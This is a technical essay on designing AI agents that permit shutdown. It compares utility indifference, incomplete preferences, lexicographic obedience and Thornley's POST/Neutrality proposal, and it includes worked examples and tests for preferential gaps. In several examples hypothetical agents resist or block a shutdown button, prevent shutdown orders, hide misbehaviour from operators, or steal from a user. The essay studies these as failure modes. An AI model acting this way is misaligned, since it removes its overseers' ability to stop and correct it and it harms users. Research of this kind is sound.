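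Applying maximality separately at each step has a similar result. After buying the tool for task 1, the agent has a gap between $(10, 0)$ and $(0, 3)$, so it may choose $(0, 3)$, although the general tool would have been better under both members. The minimum rule fails differently. The agent plans to toss a coin between the two matched pairs, which is worth $(5, 5)$. But once it has bought the tool for task 1, following the plan has a minimum of 0, and choosing task 1 with probability 3/13 gives about 2.3 under each member. If the agent foresees that it will abandon the plan, it buys the general tool and gets 4. Fixed weights avoid the problem because the agent has the same single utility function at every step.

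The compensation needed for indifference also depends on how the agent behaves over time. If the designers assume that it will draw once, they compensate shutdown to $(5, 5)$. If it draws at each step instead, it gets only $(3.25, 3.25)$ from carrying on, so shutdown is better by 1.75 under every utility function in the set. Raising the chance of a button press from 0.1 to 0.9 would then increase expected utility by 1.4 under each.

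A rule that preserves the value of the original plan has to make the agent remember that plan, which is different from making it keep judging everything by the member of the set it drew. Suppose the agent has drawn $u_1$ and bought the tool for task 1, and nobody has updated the compensation from $(5, 5)$ to $(10, 0)$. If it keeps judging everything by $u_1$, it values carrying on at 5 more than shutdown, so lowering the chance of a press from 0.5 to 0.1 is worth 2 to it. If it only keeps to the plan and judges any interference by the status quo rule, it leaves the button alone, because interfering would lose 2 under $u_2$.

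### Whether incomplete preferences complete themselves

John Wentworth and David Lorell argue that agents with gaps in their preferences have a reason to get rid of them. Their *Why Not Subagents* describes two people, John and David, who share a pizza and swap it for another only if both prefer the new one. This is the status quo rule applied one swap at a time. With invented utilities for John and David, in that order, mushroom might be worth $(2, 1)$, anchovy $(1, 3)$ and pepperoni $(3, 2)$. John vetoes swapping mushroom for anchovy, and David vetoes swapping anchovy for pepperoni. If only those two swaps are on offer, they stay with mushroom, even though both prefer pepperoni.

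They could do better with a contract. Suppose they have ten chances to replace mushroom with anchovy and twenty to replace anchovy with pepperoni. John agrees to allow every replacement of the first kind, and David agrees to allow each of the second kind with probability one half. On average, ten mushroom pizzas become anchovy and ten anchovy pizzas become pepperoni. The net result is ten fewer mushroom pizzas and ten more pepperoni, which both people prefer, with the number of anchovy pizzas unchanged. Wentworth and Lorell argue that such a contract works whenever an agent prefers one option to another and has no preference between either of them and a third. The agent would keep rewriting its preferences until it behaved as if it had a single utility function.

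The worry about shutdown is that the agent could arrange to be shut down in situations where this would barely set back its task, and prevent shutdown where continuing is valuable. The overall chance that the shutdown button is pressed might not change, but the agent, rather than its operators, would be deciding when that happens.

Thornley replied that the post's argument depends on the agent judging each swap by itself. Under what Thornley calls the Caprice Rule, an agent rejects a sequence of swaps if another available sequence is at least as good under every utility function and better under at least one. It may choose any of the rest. An agent that foresaw both swaps would not stay with mushroom, since it could end up with pepperoni. It would therefore gain nothing from the contract. An agent that couldn't foresee the later swap would still miss the chance to get pepperoni, but it wouldn't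 know this and so would have no reason to change its preferences.

Wentworth and Lorell point out that a far-sighted designer or training process might still change a short-sighted agent's preferences. Thornley answers that even then, completing the preferences doesn't always help. Suppose an agent must choose between A and B. In half of all cases, choosing B would let it later trade up to a better version of A, and in the other half, choosing A would let it later trade up to a better version of B. If it chooses A with probability $p$, it misses an improvement on its choice with probability $0.5p + 0.5(1-p)$, which is one half whatever $p$ is. If the split were 60% and 40% instead, always choosing B would reduce the failures to 40%, but only foresight could eliminate them.

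A commenter objected that the Caprice Rule completes the agent's preferences over time, since each past choice restricts later ones. Thornley thought that completion might take a very long time or never finish, but conceded a related difficulty. An agent normally has a reason to protect its preferences, because it would satisfy them less well if they changed. It has no such reason to protect a gap between two options, because if it came to prefer one of them, it would choose that option, which it already had no objection to choosing.

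#### Petersen's theorems

Petersen (2023) proves in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* that gaps in an agent's preferences need not lead it to worse results. The standard test is a money pump, a series of choices that leaves the agent with less than it could have had. For example, an agent with a gap between A and B might swap A for B and then B for a slightly worse version of A. Its preferences allow this but don't require it. Petersen's rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality, prevents it. The agent looks ahead to the plans still open to it and chooses one that is acceptable now and was not worse than any alternative available earlier. In the tool example, the agent can't buy the tool for task 1 and then switch to task 2, because that would yield $(0, 3)$, which is worse than the general tool it could have bought earlier.

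The theorems cover agents whose preferences contain no cycle that includes a strict preference. When such an agent knows all its future choices, it never ends up with a result when it preferred an available alternative. If it reconsiders its plan at each step, this also holds under uncertainty, provided that the probability of an event doesn't depend on what the agent plans to do afterwards. This condition may fail for shutdown, because operators may base their decision to press the button on what they expect the agent to do next. Petersen removes the condition for agents that plan by working backwards from their last choice. The framework assumes stable preferences, so it suits Armstrong's history-by-history compensation better than act-by-act compensation, which can reverse a preference when the agent adds an irrelevant coin toss.

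Petersen also asks whether the rule gradually narrows the agent's choices until its preferences are complete in practice, which he calls trammelling. He argues that if the agent knew about all its options from the start, it is only carrying out one of the plans it was free to choose. A mule that can't compare hay with water becomes predictable once it starts walking towards the hay, but it still had a free choice. Some narrowing can occur when unforeseen options appear. Petersen proves that at least as many options always stay open as there are classes of options that the agent can compare with each other but not with the members of any other class.

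That bound doesn't apply to most sets of utility functions, because it assumes that comparability is transitive. An option worth $(5, 3)$ is worse than both $(10, 4)$ and $(6, 6)$, so it is comparable with each, but the agent can't compare those two with each other. The options therefore don't divide into separate classes. A weaker theorem does apply, which says that the agent's choice among its available options remains free if it can't compare any two of them and has never known of an option it prefers to any of them.

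#### The worry about an early choice

In a reply to Petersen, Wentworth objected that it makes no practical difference whether a plan was compulsory or just the one the agent happened to pick. Suppose an agent has a gap between a plan that ends with the button pressed and one that ends with it unpressed. At the start it picks one, and from then on it acts as if its preferences were complete. If it picks the second plan, it might stop its operators from pressing the button.

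Petersen agreed that such behaviour would be bad and that free choice at the start isn't enough to make an agent safe to shut down. He replied that the gap is still useful because without it the agent would have a reason to make its preferred plan more likely. Thornley's proposal adds further conditions to stop the agent from interfering.

Thornley's own answer to money pumps is resolute choice, in which the agent picks a plan at the start and carries it out even if it would choose differently later. This is easy for an agent with gaps. For example, keeping to task 1 after buying the matching tool doesn't go against any preference, since the agent has none between $(10, 0)$ and $(0, 3)$. Thornley accepts that a resolute agent can behave as if it had filled a gap, but argues that this never reverses an existing preference, so filling gaps elsewhere won't make an agent resist shutdown if it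 already prefers not to.

This reply is stronger for an agent with compensated utility functions than for one that relies on a preferential gap about shutdown. The compensated agent's gaps concern its tasks, and every utility function in its set ranks shutdown and carrying on equally. If the agent completes its preferences by settling on fixed weights, the weighted sum also ranks them equally, and it ranks interference as worse if every function does. An early choice between tasks then doesn't determine how the agent treats the button, as long as the designers update the compensation to match the chosen plan. The plan must also specify what the agent will do if somebody presses the button. Otherwise, a resolute agent might treat an order to stop as a temptation to abandon its work.

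Completion would still remove two safeguards. With more than half the weight on $u_1$, the agent would choose the blocked button at $(11, 5)$ over $(10, 6)$. With any fixed weights, it would also act on small errors in the compensation that the status quo rule would have ignored. Designers who rely on the status quo rule therefore have a reason to apply it to whole plans, so that the agent can directly take what is an improvement according to every utility function in the set. If they applied the rule to single swaps, the agent would forgo that improvement and have an incentive to rewrite its preferences.

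### Putting obedience above every other goal

Another approach is to give obedience strict priority, so that disagreement about the agent's tasks can't affect whether it shuts down. Benavoli and colleagues start with a bonus for following the current instruction, whether that is to shut down or to stay on. The bonus must be larger than anything the agent could gain from its tasks by disobeying. If the agent could gain up to 10 on each task, a bonus of 15 would be enough for one task but not for two, and a designer may not know how many tasks the agent will take on. An infinite bonus wouldn't work either, because every obedient option would be worth infinity and the agent couldn't tell good work from bad. Benavoli and colleagues therefore use a lexicographic order, which ranks options by obedience first and uses task value only to break ties.

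They also recommend building this priority into the agent instead of having it learn the priority from people's choices. If the training examples don't record whether the operator wanted a shutdown, the agent learns only whether people chose shutdown more often than not. It might then always try to shut down or always try to keep running.

Strict priorities become awkward when outcomes are uncertain. Benavoli and colleagues note that an agent with an absolute rule against killing might refuse to drive a car to fetch coffee, since any drive carries some risk of a fatal accident. They consider shutdown easier because the instruction is clear and engineers can prepare for its consequences. But an agent that puts obeying shutdown instructions strictly first would prefer even a tiny increase in its chance of obeying to any useful work, so it might spend all its time testing its off switch.

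Their model also takes the instruction as given, so it doesn't address an agent that can influence whether its operators issue one. If the agent is sure to obey whether or not it is told to shut down, the two situations tie on obedience, and it compares them by task value. If working is worth 10 and being shut down is worth nothing, it has a reason to prevent the order. Compensating it for the difference would remove that reason. Now suppose the agent expects to carry out a shutdown order only 99.9% of the time, but can't fail when nobody gives the order. The 0.1% difference then counts for more than all its tasks, so its highest priority would be to avoid being told to shut down.

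In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) describes an agent that maximises a weighted sum of five scores, using large but finite weights. The scores are for deferring to people, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing its task. The task score can't exceed a fixed limit $B$, so suitable weights can prevent it from outweighing the others. One condition is that the weight on deference exceeds the weight on truthfulness, plus half the weight on avoiding irreversible effects, plus $B$ times the weight on the task. If the weights are 10, 7, 6, 5 and 1, in that order, the condition holds for $B = 1$, because 10 is more than 9.5, but fails for $B = 2$, because the total rises to 10.5.

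In a single-round game, the agent can act at once, wait for a person's approval or switch itself off. Nayebi proves that with suitable weights it always waits, tells the truth and otherwise does its task as well as it can. If the designers only approximate the scores, the chance of a violation grows at most in proportion to the error. The agent has a preference for deferring to people, which differs from indifference to shutdown. This approach depends on people being available to approve its actions.

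The extension to many rounds is much weaker than it first appears. It requires several safety margins to exceed

$$\frac{2B_{\max}\gamma}{1-\gamma},$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor, meaning the weight the agent gives to a reward one round later, and $B_{\max}$ is the sum of the four safety weights and the largest weighted task score. One of these margins is smaller than the lowest safety weight, while $B_{\max}$ is more than four times that weight. The condition can therefore hold only if $8\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ is below 1, which means that $\gamma$ is below one ninth. The agent would have to care less than a ninth as much about the next round as about the current one. For such an agent, the theorem's limit on the chance of a violation also grows more than ninefold with each extra round, so it soon says nothing unless the errors are extremely small.

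Compensation and priority for obedience are more useful together, applied at different times. Before the button is pressed, the members' compensated scores and the status quo rule keep the agent from gaining by influencing whether it is pressed. After a press, every member can use the same shutdown function, which ranks obeying above any remaining work. A small risk of failing to shut down gives the agent no reason to avoid the order if this priority applies only once the order has been given and the compensation subtracts whatever score the agent expects from trying to obey.

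## The alternative of members that disagree about shutdown

Compensation makes every utility function in the set rank shutdown and carrying on equally. The POST proposal instead leaves the agent unable to compare trajectories in which shutdown comes at different times, which means that the utility functions in the set disagree about how to rank those trajectories. Thornley published the proposal in its current form in May 2025 and last revised it in July 2026.

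POST requires wider gaps than people are likely to have. Someone who can't choose between becoming an accountant and becoming a clown would become a clown for an extra billion dollars. A POST-agent whose job is to earn money would still lack a preference between earning one dollar in a short trajectory and earning a billion in a long one. In an earlier version of the proposal, Thornley concedes that the comparison with careers fails here, but sees no reason why gaps should have a maximum size.

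Thornley argues that a POST-agent would never resist shutdown if resisting meant giving something up. This might seem to conflict with Thornley's definition of a lack of preference as sometimes choosing one option and sometimes the other, which seems to imply that the agent would resist some of the time. Thornley starts the argument by extending POST from trajectories to lotteries.

### From trajectories to lotteries

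Thornley calls two lotteries same-length if they give positive probability to exactly the same trajectory lengths, even if the probabilities are very different. For example, if an early shutdown has a 1% chance when the agent resists and a 99% chance when it doesn't, the two lotteries are still same-length.

A competent agent should face only choices of this kind, because it should never give any length a probability of zero after any action. If it did, no later evidence could change its mind, since updating a probability of zero always gives zero. It might then bet everything it had against shutdown coming at that time, for nothing in return.

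Thornley's extended condition, POSL, is that the agent has preferences only between same-length lotteries. For two lotteries with no lengths in common, this follows from POST and Lederman's Negative Dominance, which allows a preference between lotteries only if the agent also has a preference between a possible outcome of one and a possible outcome of the other. Every trajectory in one lottery differs in length from every trajectory in the other, so by POST the agent has no such preference.

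Lotteries that share some lengths but not all take more work. Suppose three states of the world are equally likely, and consider these six prospects:

| Prospect | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | short, $3 | short, $3 | short, $3 |
| B | short, $2 | short, $2 | long, $5 |
| C | short, $1 | long, $4 | long, $4 |
| D | long, $3 | long, $3 | long, $3 |
| E | short, $5 | long, $2 | long, $2 |
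| F | short, $4 | short, $4 | long, $1 |

It would be natural for the agent to prefer A to B, because A is better in two of the three states and the agent can't compare them in the third. But B is related to C in the same way, and so on down the table to F, which is related in the same way to A. An agent that always followed this reasoning would have circular preferences.

Thornley excludes such cycles with a condition called Acyclicity. Another condition, Non-Arbitrariness, applies to any agent that has some preference between partly overlapping lotteries. Such an agent must prefer one prospect to another if it prefers the first one's trajectory in states with a combined probability close enough to 1 and doesn't prefer the second one's in any state. The table uses a threshold of two thirds, but a table with more states gives the same kind of cycle for any stricter threshold. Any preference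 between partly overlapping lotteries would therefore commit the agent to a cycle, which Acyclicity rules out, so the agent has no such preferences.

Non-Arbitrariness is the least compelling of these conditions, because an agent could have a few stray preferences between overlapping lotteries without having all the others. But the proposal doesn't depend on it. Thornley notes that designers can also train agents to satisfy POSL directly, using the same method as for POST.

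### Why a neutral agent allows shutdown

POSL specifies which preferences the agent lacks, but designers also need the agent to prefer leaving the button alone. Thornley gets this preference from a condition called *If Lack of Preference, Against Costly Shifts*. Suppose an ice cream shop gives you a free cone and spins a wheel to choose the flavour, and you have no preference between the flavours. If the server offers to bias the wheel towards one of them for a dollar, you will refuse, because you would be paying to shift probability between flavours you don't rank.

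In the precise version, $X$ is a lottery over $X_1, \dots, X_n$, and the agent lacks a preference between any two of these. $Y$ is a lottery over $Y_1, \dots, Y_n$. The two lotteries may have different probabilities, but all of them are above zero. If each $X_i$ is at least as good as the corresponding $Y_i$ and at least one is better, the agent prefers $X$ to $Y$.

Thornley expects training to produce this behaviour. An agent that fetches coffee can take either of two identical cups at random without annoying anyone. If it bribed the barista to hand it the cup on the right, it would waste its user's money, so training would discourage the bribe.

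We can derive Neutrality by dividing each lottery by trajectory length. Let $X_1$ be what lottery $X$ gives if the trajectory has the shortest possible length, $X_2$ what it gives at the next length, and so on. By POSL, the agent lacks a preference between any two of these parts. So if $X$ is at least as good as $Y$ at every length and better at one, the condition on costly shifts requires the agent to prefer $X$, however the two lotteries distribute probability between lengths. In unpublished work, Sami Petersen derives Neutrality from POST and a different condition about options that the agent can compare with each other.

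Thornley's main example is an agent that cares only about making paperclips. If it allows shutdown, it makes one paperclip in the first step and probably stops there. Resisting uses up the resources for that paperclip but makes it much more likely that the agent reaches a second step, where it would make two.

| Action | Chance of the short trajectory | Paperclips if short | Chance of the long trajectory | Paperclips if long | Expected total |
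|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 0.9 | 1 | 0.1 | 3 | 1.2 |
| Resist | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 | 2 | 1.8 |

An agent that maximised the expected number of paperclips would resist shutdown, but only because resisting makes the long trajectory more likely. A neutral agent gives no weight to that. It allows shutdown because it makes one more paperclip by allowing it than by resisting, whether the trajectory is short or long.

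The general result requires resistance to be a disadvantage in the same sense. For each way of resisting, the agent must have a way of allowing shutdown that is at least as good at every length and better at some length. Neutrality then makes the agent prefer allowing shutdown, so under maximality it never resists. The same reasoning applies to causing a shutdown. Thornley thinks resistance almost always has this disadvantage, since it uses time, energy or computing power that the agent could have used for its goals. Designers can add to the disadvantage by training even a weak aversion to resisting, or by promising not to trade with an agent that resists.

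The condition fails when an agent blocks shutdown by accident. If the best site for a paperclip factory is on top of the only shutdown button, the agent can block the button without giving up any paperclips, and would make fewer if it moved the factory. Thornley recommends installing several separate means of shutdown, so that the agent is very unlikely to block them all by chance. An agent might also create other agents that resist shutdown. Thornley considers this less likely because exact copies of a neutral agent are also neutral, and making capable copies that are not neutral would probably take a new training process, which people could watch for.

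### Writing POST as a set of utility functions

POST looks like a natural candidate for a set of utility functions, because the functions can agree about trajectories of the same length and disagree about the rest. For the paperclip agent, let each member give a trajectory of length $l$ the utility

$$u_b = (\text{number of paperclips}) + b_l,$$

where $b_l$ is a constant for that length. The set contains one member for every possible choice of constants. All members prefer more paperclips when the length is the same. When the lengths differ, some members have constants that favour the short trajectory and others have constants that favour the long one, however many paperclips each contains. The agent therefore has a gap between every pair of trajectories of different lengths, as POST requires.

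The set fails when the agent has to choose between Allow and Resist. The expected utility of Allow is $0.9(1 + b_1) + 0.1(3 + b_2)$, and that of Resist is $0.1(0 + b_1) + 0.9(2 + b_2)$. Subtracting gives

$$\text{Allow} - \text{Resist} = -0.6 + 0.8(b_1 - b_2).$$

Members rank Allow higher when $b_1 - b_2$ is above 0.75 and Resist higher when it is below 0.75. The agent therefore has a gap between the two actions, so under maximality it may resist shutdown, although Neutrality requires it to prefer Allow.

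Increasing the number of paperclips lost by resisting doesn't make the members agree. Suppose resisting loses a million paperclips at every length and reduces the chance of an early shutdown by only 0.001. Members whose constant for the long trajectory exceeds their constant for the short one by more than about a billion paperclips still rank resisting higher. Since the constants can be any size, the members agree only when both actions give exactly the same probability to each length. The agent then prefers the action with more expected paperclips.

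Designers could remove the members that favour Resist, but every remaining member would have $b_1 - b_2$ above 0.75. The agent would then prefer a short trajectory to a long one with half a paperclip more, which violates POST. Designers could instead use the status quo rule with Allow as the default, and the agent would leave the button alone. But most ordinary work changes the chance of shutdown at least slightly, if only by affecting what the operators think of the agent. The members would disagree about every such change, so the agent would hardly ever leave its default for something more useful.

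A different choice of members can't solve the problem either. Thornley proves that neutral agents violate Independence, which every set of expected-utility functions satisfies under the unanimity rule. The proof uses lotteries $X$ and $Y$, and then mixes each in equal parts with a third lottery $Z$, a long trajectory with a total of 1:

| Lottery | Chance of the short trajectory | Average total if short | Chance of the long trajectory | Average total if long |
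|---|---|---|---|---|
| $X$ | 0.8 | 1 | 0.2 | 6 |
| $Y$ | 0.2 | 1 | 0.8 | 5 |
| Half $X$, half $Z$ | 0.4 | 1 | 0.6 | 1.83 |
| Half $Y$, half $Z$ | 0.1 | 1 | 0.9 | 2.78 |

A neutral agent prefers $X$ to $Y$ because they are equal when short and $X$ is better when long. After each is mixed with $Z$, the agent prefers the mixture with $Y$. $Z$ makes up five sixths of the long trajectories in the mixture with $X$ but only five ninths of those in the mixture with $Y$, so it lowers the average for $X$ much more.

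The set with free constants also shows which step of Thornley's argument conflicts with unanimity. The set satisfies POST, POSL and even Negative Dominance, and breaks only the condition against costly shifts. Negative Dominance conflicts with Independence in Lederman's example of apples and oranges, but that conflict arises only when the agent can't compare either of two outcomes with a third but can compare their average with it. Trajectories of different lengths never have such an average.

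Tied options meet this condition automatically, because moving probability between them changes nothing, and giving something up to do so makes the result worse under at least one member and better under none. But if two members rank a pair of options in opposite orders, moving probability towards either option improves the result under the member that ranks it higher, even after a small enough sacrifice. Unanimity then permits the agent to make that sacrifice. The customer who refuses to bribe the server behaves like someone with a tie between flavours, even if the lack of preference is really a gap. A POST-agent needs a gap to have useful preferences within each length, but it must refuse such sacrifices as if it had a tie.

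Utility indifference has the same limit. Act-by-act compensation also violates Independence, and Armstrong's history-by-history method doesn't suit a button that people decide whether to press. In the forms that work for an ordinary shutdown button, neither proposal is a set of expected-utility functions under unanimity.

### Choosing between short-term and long-term gains

Neutrality doesn't determine which action to choose when one is better for a short trajectory and another for a long one, so designers need a stronger condition to make the agent useful. Thornley gives the example of an agent that can add one dollar to its user's account now, or invest and add three dollars in the next step if it is still running. Either way, there is a 1% chance that shutdown comes first. Investing is better unless that happens, in which case taking the dollar is better.

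Under the stronger condition, Neutrality+, the agent adds up how well an action does at each length and ignores the probabilities of the lengths. Taking the dollar scores $1 + 1 = 2$, because the user has one dollar at either length. Investing scores $0 + 3 = 3$, so the agent invests. Allow scores $1 + 3 = 4$ and Resist scores $0 + 2 = 2$, so the agent still allows shutdown.

The sum makes sense only if the agent's utilities for short and long trajectories have a common scale. Designers can set the scale by training the agent to be indifferent between two lotteries, each with an even chance of a short or a long trajectory. One pays a dollar only if the trajectory is short, and the other pays a dollar only if it is long. This makes an extra dollar count equally at both lengths. To ensure that the agent has a tie here rather than another gap, they also train it to reliably choose whichever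 lottery they improve.

The investment example shows how the proof works. Investing is worth $(0, 3)$ and taking the dollar is worth $(1, 1)$, with the short trajectory's total first. By Neutrality, the agent prefers investing to an even-chance lottery worth $(0, 2.5)$, since investing is equally good if the trajectory is short and better if it is long. Moving 1.2 from the long trajectory to the short one turns this lottery into $(1.2, 1.3)$, and the agent is indifferent to the move because of the common scale. It prefers $(1.2, 1.3)$ to $(1, 1)$ by Neutrality, because both numbers are higher. By transitivity, it prefers investing to taking the dollar. With more than two lengths, the proof repeats such moves and uses a weak form of Independence, which applies only to ties between lotteries with the same probabilities of each length.

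An agent that satisfies Neutrality+ has complete preferences over all same-length lotteries with finitely many lengths. If competent agents only face choices of this kind, the agent has no gaps in its preferences among its actual options. Its incomplete preferences matter because training on choices between different lengths teaches it to ignore the probability of each length, which it keeps doing in deployment. The agent would then have few gaps to fill later, although an agent that violates Independence may still face money pumps and so have a reason to change its preferences. Thornley expects such changes to take effort and usually be easy to notice.

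Neutrality+ can also require resistance where Neutrality leaves the choice open. In one of Thornley's examples, an agent that resists and survives takes this as evidence of its power and expects to make ten paperclips in the second step instead of two. Allow still gives 1 if the trajectory is short and 3 if it is long, while resisting now gives 0 and 10. With both lengths on the same scale, Allow scores 4 under Neutrality+ and resisting scores 10, so the agent resists. An agent with act-by-act compensation would also resist if the long trajectory were the one without a button press, since it would compare only 3 with 10.

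Thornley replies that surviving after a feeble attempt to resist would be even stronger evidence of power. If a feeble attempt gives 0 and 11, the agent prefers it to a serious one. In the example, a feeble attempt raises the chance of surviving the first step only from 0.1 to 0.1001. Surviving without resisting would also be good news for the agent, since it suggests that people are willing to let it work. These are reasonable guesses about what an agent would infer, but they are not part of the proof, and designers would have to test them.

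### What each proposal ignores

Both proposals stop an agent from valuing its influence over the button by removing the probability of shutdown from its calculations. They differ in how much else they remove. With a single button, the two can be written in the same form. If $a$ is an act, its score is

$$w_P\,\mathbf{E}[u \mid \text{pressed}; a] + w_N\,\mathbf{E}[u \mid \text{not pressed}; a],$$

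where the weights $w_P$ and $w_N$ are fixed and don't depend on the act. Neutrality+ gives both cases a positive weight. Utility indifference with act-by-act compensation sets $w_P$ to zero, so the agent ignores everything that happens if somebody presses the button.

In the earlier emergency stop example, a compensated agent leaves out the stop to raise the project's value from 10 to 10.01, even though this lowers the value of shutdown from 0 to −1,000. An agent that satisfies Neutrality+ and gives shutdown and carrying on equal weight scores keeping the stop at 10 and leaving it out at −989.99, so it keeps the stop. It would leave the stop out only if shutdown had less than a hundred-thousandth of the weight of carrying on.

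Thornley lists the agent's attention to shutdown as an advantage over Armstrong's and Holtman's proposals. But the emergency stop matters to the agent only if its goals include what happens when it shuts down, and an agent that counts only the paperclips it has made gains nothing from stopping safely. A neutral agent also won't sacrifice anything merely to make shutdown more likely. If repairing a broken receiver for the shutdown signal means making one fewer paperclip and has no effect except to raise the chance of an early shutdown, the agent leaves the receiver broken. Holtman's penalty for losing working shutdown equipment would still be useful here.

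Thornley claims that Neutrality+ also has an advantage with long-term investments. A compensated agent makes these investments even when shutdown will almost certainly come before they pay off. With Neutrality+, designers can choose weights that make the agent behave as if early shutdown had any probability they like. For example, if an extra dollar on a short trajectory counts as much as fifty cents on a long one, the agent acts as if the short trajectory were half as likely.

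The two proposals differ less than they first appear to, because the weights stay fixed when the actual probabilities change. Suppose the operators announce that they will probably shut the agent down after the first step, so that the chance of a short trajectory rises from 1% to 99%. Taking the dollar is now worth $1 in expectation, and investing is worth three cents. An agent that weights the two trajectories equally still invests. If the designers had given the short trajectory more than twice the weight of the long one, the agent would take the dollar, but it would also have taken it before the announcement, when investing was worth $2.97. Both proposals therefore produce some of what Holtman calls bureaucratic blindness, though designers who use Neutrality+ can choose the weights so that it occurs where it does the least damage.

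Neutral agents and compensated agents can both hold accurate beliefs about their influence over shutdown. This is safer than training an agent to believe that shutdown is impossible. Thornley points out that an agent with this false belief might discover the truth, or distort its other beliefs to protect the false one. Compensated agents lack a training method, however, because Armstrong and Holtman specify utility functions without explaining how to give them to a trained agent. POST includes a way of rewarding agents that has worked in simple settings.

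The POST proposal also has no compensation term for designers to miscalculate, because a neutral agent never balances the value of a short trajectory against that of a long one. An error in the weights changes how the agent trades short-term gains against long-term ones, but doesn't make it value a change in the chance of shutdown.

Neither proposal automatically handles members that disagree about the task. Thornley derives Neutrality+ for an agent with complete preferences at each length. For the report-writing agent, designers could score the options separately under each member and apply the unanimity rule to the scores. The agent would then prefer leaving the button alone if this were better at every length under every member. But if blocking the button affected the agent's work in a way that increased utility under one member, the scores could rank the options differently and the agent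 might block the button, just as it might with compensation.

### Recklessness and lost performance

A neutral agent ignores the chance of shutdown, and so ignores a good reason to behave well. In Thornley's example, an agent that cares only about its user's bank balance can earn $1 by working or steal $2. It will earn another $100 either way if it keeps running, but stealing makes early shutdown very likely.

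| Action | Chance of early shutdown | Balance if shutdown is early | Balance if shutdown is late | Expected balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work | 0.01 | $1 | $101 | $100 |
| Steal | 0.99 | $2 | $102 | $3 |

Stealing pays one dollar more at each length, so a neutral agent steals, which costs the user an expected $97. A compensated agent makes the same choice, because it compares only the late balances.

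Thorstad compares this reasoning to a bad argument for not paying taxes, which is that you will either go to jail or you won't, and either way you would be better off having kept the money. The argument ignores that paying makes jail less likely. Similarly, the neutral agent takes the length of its run as given and does as well as it can within that length, although a longer run might let it do far more good.

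Thorstad also describes a small grid in which an agent collects coins. The run lasts two steps unless the agent presses a button that adds three more, which gives it time to collect more coins. An ordinary reinforcement-learning agent learns to press the button, while one trained for POST randomises between the short and long runs. If the short run yields one coin and the long run a hundred, choosing each with equal probability yields 50.5 coins on average instead of 100. This loss has no upper limit, because a designer can always add coins to the long run. Cullen and colleagues' measure of usefulness leaves the loss out, because it compares the agent only with the best possible performance at the same length. Thorstad regards the loss as an unnecessarily high "safety tax" if the danger of shutdown resistance is smaller than those who warn of it believe.

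Thornley had already discussed a similar analogy. In an example from the philosopher James Joyce, a shady character asks for ten dollars to protect your parked car. Whether you return to an intact windscreen or a broken one, you would rather not have paid, but you should still pay because paying makes the damage less likely. Thornley replies that refusing to pay is a mistake only because you prefer paying and having an intact windscreen to not paying and having a broken one. The neutral agent has no corresponding preference for a long trajectory over a short one, so it isn't making a mistake by its own standards. This answers the charge of irrationality but not the complaint about performance, because the user in the theft example does care whether the agent goes on to earn another $100.

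The coin grid, on the other hand, exaggerates one part of the problem. Its agent randomises because it can choose the length of its run with certainty. If Thornley is right that deployed agents always face same-length lotteries, they will refuse to give up anything for a longer run, rather than choose randomly between short and long ones. POST also doesn't prevent an agent from working on long projects or looking after itself. Length depends on when people send the shutdown signal, so an accident that disables the agent leaves the length unchanged. Thornley imagines a rubbish-collecting robot that can cross a busy road at once, with an even chance of collecting four units of rubbish or none, or wait for a gap in the traffic and be sure of three. Shutdown will come at the same time either way, so the robot compares an average of two with three and waits.

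This definition of length works only if nothing the agent does after receiving the signal counts towards its goals. Otherwise, among trajectories in which the signal comes at the same time, the agent would prefer those in which it ignores the signal and keeps working.

On recklessness, Thornley says that people will sometimes dislike an agent's choices unless it wants exactly what they want, but that they can at least shut down a neutral agent afterwards and retrain it. If they teach the agent in the theft example to care about obeying the law, so that stealing is worth nothing in the first step instead of two dollars, working becomes the better option at both lengths and the agent works. Designers would need to get POST right on the first attempt, but could correct the agent's other preferences as they found faults.

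This is a good answer for harm that people notice quickly and can repair. It is weaker when an agent can do serious, irreversible damage in a single step, because the prospect of shutdown doesn't deter the agent and retraining comes too late. A neutral agent may also hide misbehaviour from people who would obstruct it without shutting it down. Having its bank account seized, for example, would reduce what it can earn at a given length. Operators can remove much of the incentive to hide by responding to misbehaviour with shutdown instead of lesser penalties.

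Thorstad therefore identifies a real drawback, but how much it matters depends on the agent's work. Where people rarely shut an agent down and its choices have little effect on when they do, ignoring the chance of shutdown does almost no harm. The drawback is greatest where fear of shutdown would have been the agent's main reason to behave well. Designers would then have to build reasons for good behaviour into its preferences at each length. They would have to do the same for compensated agents, which are equally indifferent to the prospect of being stopped.

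## Training and testing such an agent

An agent may choose either of two options if it is indifferent between them or has a preferential gap between them, so random choice doesn't show which design a trained agent has. The randomness may not come from either design, since people and animals also choose inconsistently when they face the same options again, and researchers dispute why. To tell these cases apart, a tester has to change the options slightly and see how the agent's choices change.

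### The improvement test

Suppose an agent sometimes chooses A and sometimes B. A tester could proceed in four steps:

1. Offer A and B many times in separate sessions, so that the agent can't remember its earlier choices, and shuffle the order of the options.
2. Improve A slightly to make A+, and check how reliably the agent chooses A+ over A.
3. Offer A+ against B. Then improve B instead, and offer B+ against A.
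4. Increase the improvements until the choice becomes deterministic, and record how large they had to be.

The table shows the expected effect of an improvement worth 0.1. The noisy agent has a single utility function, and its probability of choosing the better option rises gradually with the difference in utility (here, by a standard logistic formula).

| Source of the randomness | A+ against A | A+ against B | B+ against A |
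|---|---|---|---|
| Indifference | Always A+ | Always A+ | Always B+ |
| Preferential gap | Always A+ | Random | Random |
| Noise | A+ 52.5% of the time | A+ 52.5% of the time | B+ 52.5% of the time |

Telling 52.5% from 50% reliably takes about 3,000 choices, so offering A+ against B is a slow way to distinguish the noisy agent from an agent with a gap. Offering A+ against A is much quicker. An agent with a gap always takes A+, while the noisy agent has about a 1 in 400,000 chance of taking it twenty times in a row.

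Some noise can still be mistaken for a gap. An agent might compare A+ with A accurately because they differ in one respect, but compare either with B inaccurately because they differ from B in many. The fourth step helps distinguish noise from a gap. As the improvements grow, the noisy agent should choose the better option more often, whereas an agent that draws a member of its set at random keeps the same frequencies until a member changes its ranking. In the earlier example of the standard and thorough reports, that change happens when the standard report has improved by 3.

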